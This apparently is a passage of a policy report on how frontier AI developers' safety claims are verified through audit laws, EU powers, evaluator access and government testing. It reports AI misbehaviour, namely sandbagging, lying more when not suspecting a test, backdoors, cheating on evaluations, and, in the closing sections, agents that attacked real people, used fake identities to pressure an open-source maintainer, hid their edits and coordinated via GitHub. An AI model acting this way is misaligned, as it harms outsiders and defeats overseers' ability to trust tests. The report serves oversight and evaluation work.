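Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 prepare for audits but do not require any. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisation", an AI auditor that the state has recognised as expert in assessing risk. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements, selection criteria and procedures for removing an organisation that falls short. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets no deadline for the agency to approve any organisation,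 and it states that developers do not have to hire an approved one.

Developers may still have a reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant, though not conclusive. The company being assessed may pay the auditor market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each approved organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but it does not have to report what it found at the companies it assessed.

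The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they have this recognition. By 1 January 2029, the agency must open a public registry, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state AI law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who has worked for the company on the matters under audit must wait 12 months before auditing them.

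AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of each audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would help readers tell a clean result from one where the auditor never saw the important records. But the auditor gives the report to the company, which does not have to publish it. Auditors register by supplying their credentials and procedures. This does not test their competence, and the state must say prominently that it does not endorse them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 draft, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, explained that the registry would help to identify reliable auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future".

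### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The duties to have a framework and to commission annual audits both start a year later. Much of the rest of the law copies California's, including the definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident once they have grounds to reasonably believe it occurred.

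Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

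This audit could catch several falsehoods that California relies on whistleblowers to expose. An auditor can ask for evidence that a promised safety review took place. The audited section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has some responsibility for checking whether such statements are true, though how much is unclear. The law does not require the auditor to test any models, and an auditor who only reads the company's test records could miss a dangerous ability that its testers missed.

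The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The audit provisions don't entitle them to the unredacted report, but a separate clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds out of public records, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain one.

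Illinois's law also makes it easier to tell which companies it covers. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay their share of the cost of administering the law. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that they are covered and ask about any that are missing.

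Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for employees, with the same monthly and quarterly updates. SB 53 also includes a rule on the burden of proof, which the Illinois section lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California.

### New York relies on a regulator

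New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced a 2025 version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the act exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must also send confidential quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The act requires no independent audit and has no whistleblower provisions.

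New York instead has a regulator with experience of examining companies. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, that developers must keep records for it to examine, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could check a company's public statements against its internal records without waiting for a whistleblower. That might verify more than an Illinois audit would, but only if the office has enough staff who understand the records.

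### The EU can test models itself

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a direct way to check a developer's claims. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

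Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. These powers go further than the American bans on misleading statements, because the Commission chooses the questions and an incomplete answer is an offence.

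Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may also request access to the model through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

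Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which trigger duties for its provider. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. A developer that misjudged its own model could therefore face questions from the panel.

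The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But providers do not need the Commission's approval before release, and the Commission does not have to evaluate any particular model. It can verify a claim only if it has the staff and computing to do so and chooses to use its powers.

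The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can use to show legal compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk before release, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for a failed search is realistic while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means that the shortage can excuse a developer from independent testing.

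The table compares what the laws do about six claims a developer might make. The American fines apply only to large developers.

| Developer's claim | Duty | Who could find it false | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our model is below the training threshold | None in SB 53 to disclose the figure | Staff with training records; investigators who obtain them | California: $1 million for each required document not published |
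| We follow our safety framework | Publish it and comply; annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Staff; attorney general; Illinois auditor | California: $1 million per violation. Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| The risk from our released model is low | US states: summarise risk assessments. EU: evaluate and reduce systemic risk | Outside testers, in part; attorney general; European Commission | State fines as above. EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million |
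| Our internal use of models is safe | Send the state confidential summaries | Staff; officials, if the summaries contradict other evidence | State fines as above |
| We have had no critical incident | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in Illinois and New York | Victims; staff; members of the public | State fines as above |
| Our unreleased weights are secure | California and Illinois: describe and follow security practices. EU: adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Staff; Illinois auditor; European Commission | State and EU fines as above |

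### California's suit against OpenAI

In the most prominent enforcement action so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about this. CBS News and Associated Press report that the case relies on public nuisance law, and CBS also cites the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither mentions SB 53 as a ground, so the suit does not appear to rest on it.

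The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions only unfair and fraudulent practices.

Bonta probably chose which law to use for a practical reason. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Under SB 53, he could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation when a company fails to publish, report, tell the truth or follow a framework, but the law does not directly require a company to test its models safely. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the state can use older, broader laws.

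The dispute also shows how much investigators depend on a developer's cooperation. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The article, citing CyberScoop, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had replied with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

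OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

SB 53's incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot use them to judge between the two accounts. The public won't even know whether OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face unless OpenAI or the state discloses it. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, to seek the internal records that they say the subpoena did not turn up.

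## What does a verifier need to see?

A court may eventually order OpenAI to hand over its internal records, but most people who check a developer's claims see only what the developer agrees to show them. How much they see determines which claims they can test and which mistakes they are likely to make. They may miss a real danger (a false negative) or report one that is absent or exaggerated (a false positive). Deeper access generally reduces both kinds of error, but each kind of access also introduces errors of its own.

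### Testing from outside

A verifier's minimum access is the public interface, the same app or API that customers use. This is enough to check claims about a released model's everyday abilities. Tests through it can also show that a safeguard fails, but they provide much weaker evidence that one works. If a model refuses 300 harmful requests in a row, it could still fail on as many as 1 in 100 such requests, at 95 percent confidence, and an attacker would not pick requests at random.

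Refusals also hide what a model can do. If a model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Limits on the number of requests can leave the tester with too few answers for a reliable result, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. False positives, in which a tester credits a model with a dangerous ability it lacks, come mostly from the tester's lack of expertise, because a recipe for a weapon can look convincing and still not work.

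A developer can remove much of this ambiguity by giving the tester access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. It can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The tester can then check a claim about risk by measuring what the model could do if the safeguards failed. The tester can also test the safeguards by running the same requests with them on and off.

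Customers cannot use the unprotected version, so quoting its results as the risk of the released product overstates that risk. The results can also understate the model's abilities, because the tester may not have found the prompts or tools that bring out its best work, or because the model may be "sandbagging" (doing badly on purpose).

Sandbagging is easier to spot in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Public products often show only a summary, but the raw text lets a tester see whether the model misunderstood a question, refused it or decided to fail it. The tester can also begin to check claims about the model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives users. However, a model can leave its real reasons out of the text, and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Searching for alarming phrases will also turn up cases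 where the model considered a bad idea and rejected it.

### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A verifier can use it to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to show it. If a small amount of training on harmless examples gets the model to answer dangerous questions, safety training had not removed the knowledge. This test matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

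The extra training may also teach the model an ability it did not have, producing a false positive, so the tester has to keep the dangerous facts out of the training examples. A failed attempt proves little, because someone with better examples or more computing might succeed.

Developers can also give the tester "log-probabilities", which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single run by combining the probabilities of its pieces. This works only for answers that the tester thinks to look for.

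White-box access also includes the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) write in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that testing without it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. The case for white-box access is strongest for hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, where a secret phrase makes a model behave differently. A tester without white-box access has to guess the phrase, while one who has it can narrow the search by calculating which inputs the model's output is unusually sensitive to. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, and they doubt that even the full training data would make up for a lack of white-box access.

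Testers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. One method is to add a "steering vector", a pattern of activity meant to push the model towards, say, more cautious answers. If the model responds as expected, the tester has some evidence about what causes that behaviour.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The methods can also mislead. A pattern researchers have labelled "lying" may also appear when the model writes fiction, and a strong intervention may cause behaviour that would never occur in normal use. Finding no suspicious pattern does not prove that the model is safe, because even its developers understand only part of what happens inside it.

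### One claim at three depths

Suppose a developer says that its model rarely deceives anyone. The claim can pass a test that looks only at the model's outputs but seem doubtful once the tester reads the model's reasoning.

Suppose a tester puts a model in 200 situations where lying would help it. It lies in four, a rate of 2 percent, and the developer's claim passes. The tester then obtains the model's raw reasoning and finds that in 150 of the situations it remarked that it was probably in a test. All four lies came from the other 50, where the rate was 8 percent. The developer's claim now looks doubtful, but four lies are too few to refute it, because the true rate in situations like those 50 could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent.

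With white-box access, the tester could look for the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, suppress it, and run all 200 situations again. If the model then lied more often, its earlier honesty would have depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested. If it didn't, the claim would be better supported, although the tester might have suppressed the wrong activity.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, raised this problem about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had a week or less with the model before release. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May 2026 event in Brussels on access for outside evaluators had the same worry, and thought that evaluators might need to see the model's raw reasoning and internals.

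### Records and staff

Even a perfect test of one model says little about the company that made it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a sound result about one part as a result about the whole. They describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor tests the public model while a riskier one runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result no longer applies.
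- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful task in a chat may carry it out in small steps when it has tools.
- The company protects its public interface well but leaves the stored weights exposed.

To avoid these errors, an auditor needs company records and conversations with staff. These sources are also the main way to test claims about process, security and internal use. Records of computing use, for example, can reveal a model that the company never mentioned.

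Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research only after the attack. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It stands to gain because it is preparing to do this work itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

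Records can also mislead evaluators. A form may be missing because somebody forgot the paperwork, even though the safety review took place, and a complete set of forms may describe a review that nobody took seriously. Interviews can reveal these errors if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, an evaluator who interviews OpenAI's staff will have to consider whether fear is affecting their answers.

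### Three levels of model access

A company that says it gave an evaluator "access" could mean almost anything described above. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that would let everyone use the same terms. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What the evaluator can establish |
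|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries to several versions, including helpful-only ones; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Basic facts about training topics, instructions and safeguards; the company's assertions about its own tests | Obvious dangers and weaknesses |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the company's tests; settings for tools | More reliable estimates of dangerous abilities; targeted tests of safeguards |
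| AL3, white-box | Full view and control of internal activity; custom training methods; the filters themselves | Full test reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of training data | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, including some hidden behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They interpret the three levels as matching three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, though they acknowledge that others may disagree.

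Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than customers have, and developers have not always provided it in full. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues use that as the minimum for AL1. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They could run existing tests but had little time to build new ones or find out why a test had failed. Testers in a hurry are more likely to miss an ability or accept a surprising result without repeating it. But a developer may keep changing its model during a month of testing, and then the results describe a slightly different model from the one customers receive.

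Publications already define the labels differently. A report from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, adopts AL1 to AL3 but places raw reasoning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" therefore needs to list what that access included.

### Four levels of assurance

The access levels describe what an evaluator can do with a model. Readers of an audit also need to know how far they can rely on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this, and the levels cover the company as well as its models.

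| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, decision records, interviews | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
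| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks of hardware | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new tricks; chips that somebody compromised before delivery; unknown flaws in cryptography |

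The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor looks for direct evidence but assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not deceiving anyone. This would catch many problems in developers' published claims, such as a company choosing its most flattering test results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. This level comes closest to the inspections that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on, and Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China.

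A high level on one scale does not guarantee a high level on the other. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could learn a great deal about it without knowing whether the company has a more dangerous one, so any conclusion about the company would deserve little confidence.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million annual audit would cost 1 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large under SB 53, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Money is therefore not the main obstacle for the largest developers, though an auditor who depends on their payments may be less independent.

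In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Most outside evaluators had no more access than the public, and Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They hoped that AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year, given enough investment. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but guessed that the two might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if major investment began at once. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but the group is unusually frank about what each audit would miss.

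Access has improved since then. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

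These arrangements could support an AAL-2 audit, because they may give evaluators the documents and interviews it requires, but they don't amount to AAL-3. An employee cannot necessarily inspect a model's weights or demand any record in the company, and a small team cannot read everything it is allowed to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the METR team, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR can still learn a lot if it chooses a few claims itself and follows each one through the company's records.

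### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers object that each additional person with access increases the risk of secrets leaking. The fullest study of this risk is Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the report of a RUSI task force. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. They rated how much each type of access adds to each security risk. The table shows some of the ratings.

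| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

Every type of access carries some risk, but the ability to change a model's internals carries the most, because someone could insert a backdoor or remove a safeguard for every later user. A rival can train an imitation of the model using many ordinary queries, and log-probabilities can reveal details of its design. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an evaluation make every type of access more dangerous.

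The ratings reflect expert opinion, not a count of incidents. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples don't involve evaluators. The closest example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta sent it to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak shows the danger of handing out copies, but an evaluator can do white-box work without a copy. Tlaie and Farrell describe letting evaluators run whatever analysis they like on a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can also test changes on an isolated copy of the model, so that a mistake or a malicious change never reaches customers.

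Other industries have remedies for most of the remaining risks. Companies considering a merger use "clean rooms", where selected people study confidential files without passing them on to colleagues who could exploit them. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators, recording their sessions, giving them only the access their task requires, and making their accounts expire automatically. A developer can also require evaluators to read its most sensitive documents on its premises, as the Illinois audit law allows. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas on a chip, might eventually let evaluators do some of this work remotely.

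On-site work protects secrets well, but it can make the evaluator less independent. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to be able to run tests that the developer cannot watch, so that the developer cannot prepare its models for them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, AI companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe the evaluators as they work. Another proposal would stop evaluators from working inside two rival companies at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would spread the few qualified evaluators more thinly and make it harder for them to compare companies.

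Secrecy also limits what evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic says it cannot publish some safety information because criminals could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, and that it therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. This compromise is sensible if the evaluators decide what to say. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

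Staff time is a weaker objection. Company staff have to set up access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard contract terms. They think developers can already provide AL2 access and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. This seems right for log-probabilities and fine-tuning through a controlled interface, since developers have offered both to outsiders before. Security is a much stronger objection to letting people copy weights or training data, which evaluators rarely need to do.

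A developer can always say that a request for access is too dangerous to grant, and an outsider will find it hard to judge whether that is true. Brundage and colleagues propose a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, and an arbitrator should settle any dispute. A developer could then no longer expect a clean report if it kept its records closed.

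## What can government testing institutes establish?

Britain and the United States both have official institutes that test frontier models, but neither is a regulator, and developers can usually refuse them access, as they can other evaluators. When developers cooperate, the institutes can show that a model has a dangerous ability or misbehaves under particular conditions. They can rarely show that a dangerous ability is absent, or that a model will behave as well when customers use it as it did in the test.

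### Two institutes that depend on cooperation

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they can act without supervision, and how well their safeguards hold. It has no statutory right to see any model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access before release, that it will learn of incidents, or that a company will act when AISI thinks a model less safe than the company does. The MPs want a separate regulator with legal powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. On 30 November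 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Companies have given AISI a good deal of access, though no law requires them to. AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. Developers have let it test models before release and with their cyber classifiers turned off, which customers cannot do.

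Time for testing is harder to get. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's ideal for future testing, which has three tiers. A worrying result in one tier would lead to testing in the next.

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
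| Standard | Elicitation adapted to the model, new attack strategies, some testing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

Outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological abilities, had four business days with Astra. An institute on a similar schedule could finish the light tier and perhaps the standard one, but not the deep assessment that a large jump in ability calls for.

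The public may not see AISI's findings until after a model is released. AISI published its study of Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Its hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two weeks after that model's release, and the Prime Minister saw them first, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI relies on companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, but it has still published results that were awkward for OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself.

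The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's measurement standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI grew out of a safety institute that the government set up under a 2023 executive order. Taylor recalls that more than 200 organisations initially joined the institute's consortium, but that its small team lacked the money and access to work inside the frontier developers, a gap he says remains. A June 2026 executive order provides for a classified test of cyber abilities to define which models count as "covered frontier models". The public cannot check this test, though officials may learn a lot from it.

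The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They can test a model whose weights are public without the developer's consent. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of one such model, China's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber abilities.

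### What a successful attack proves

A test is most conclusive when the model succeeds. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for attack exercises (a "cyber range") that imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

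GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78 percent.

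That figure applies only to this network and these conditions. The models had no safeguards, and no security team responded to the attacks. AISI had turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services directly, so they began further inside the network than AISI intended. A well-defended company would be harder to attack, but these caveats do not explain why two generations of Astra repeatedly finished a test that Sol could not.

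Sol's failures are weaker evidence than Astra's successes. If Sol also had 12 attempts, it would have a 5 percent chance of failing them all even with a true success rate of 22 percent. A better harness, a larger budget or a human helper might also raise that rate. For the same reason, AISI describes even the Astra results as minimum capabilities.

A model's success on a test can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore have to check how a model solved a task before crediting it with the skill the task was designed to test.

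### A test that reached real people

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened a few months earlier, when it left the internet on during an exercise comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The models worked as agents, using tools to pursue a goal over many steps. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

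In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them.

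The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data started leaving through the Tor anonymity network, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation.

AISI's mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models with safety training had not seemed to need that instruction. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers.

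The incident proves that Mythos 5 can take unsanctioned actions without being asked, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model does so. Nine of the model's 43 runs, about a fifth, included an unsanctioned action. However, most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents built on what it had left, so the runs were not independent.

A tester can also put outsiders at risk. AISI was not the only one to do so. A private cybersecurity tester reported that its models had exploited parts of the open internet, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. The restrictions will make tests safer but may make them less realistic, because testers cannot see what a model would do with tools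 it cannot reach.

### The same behaviour in a simulation

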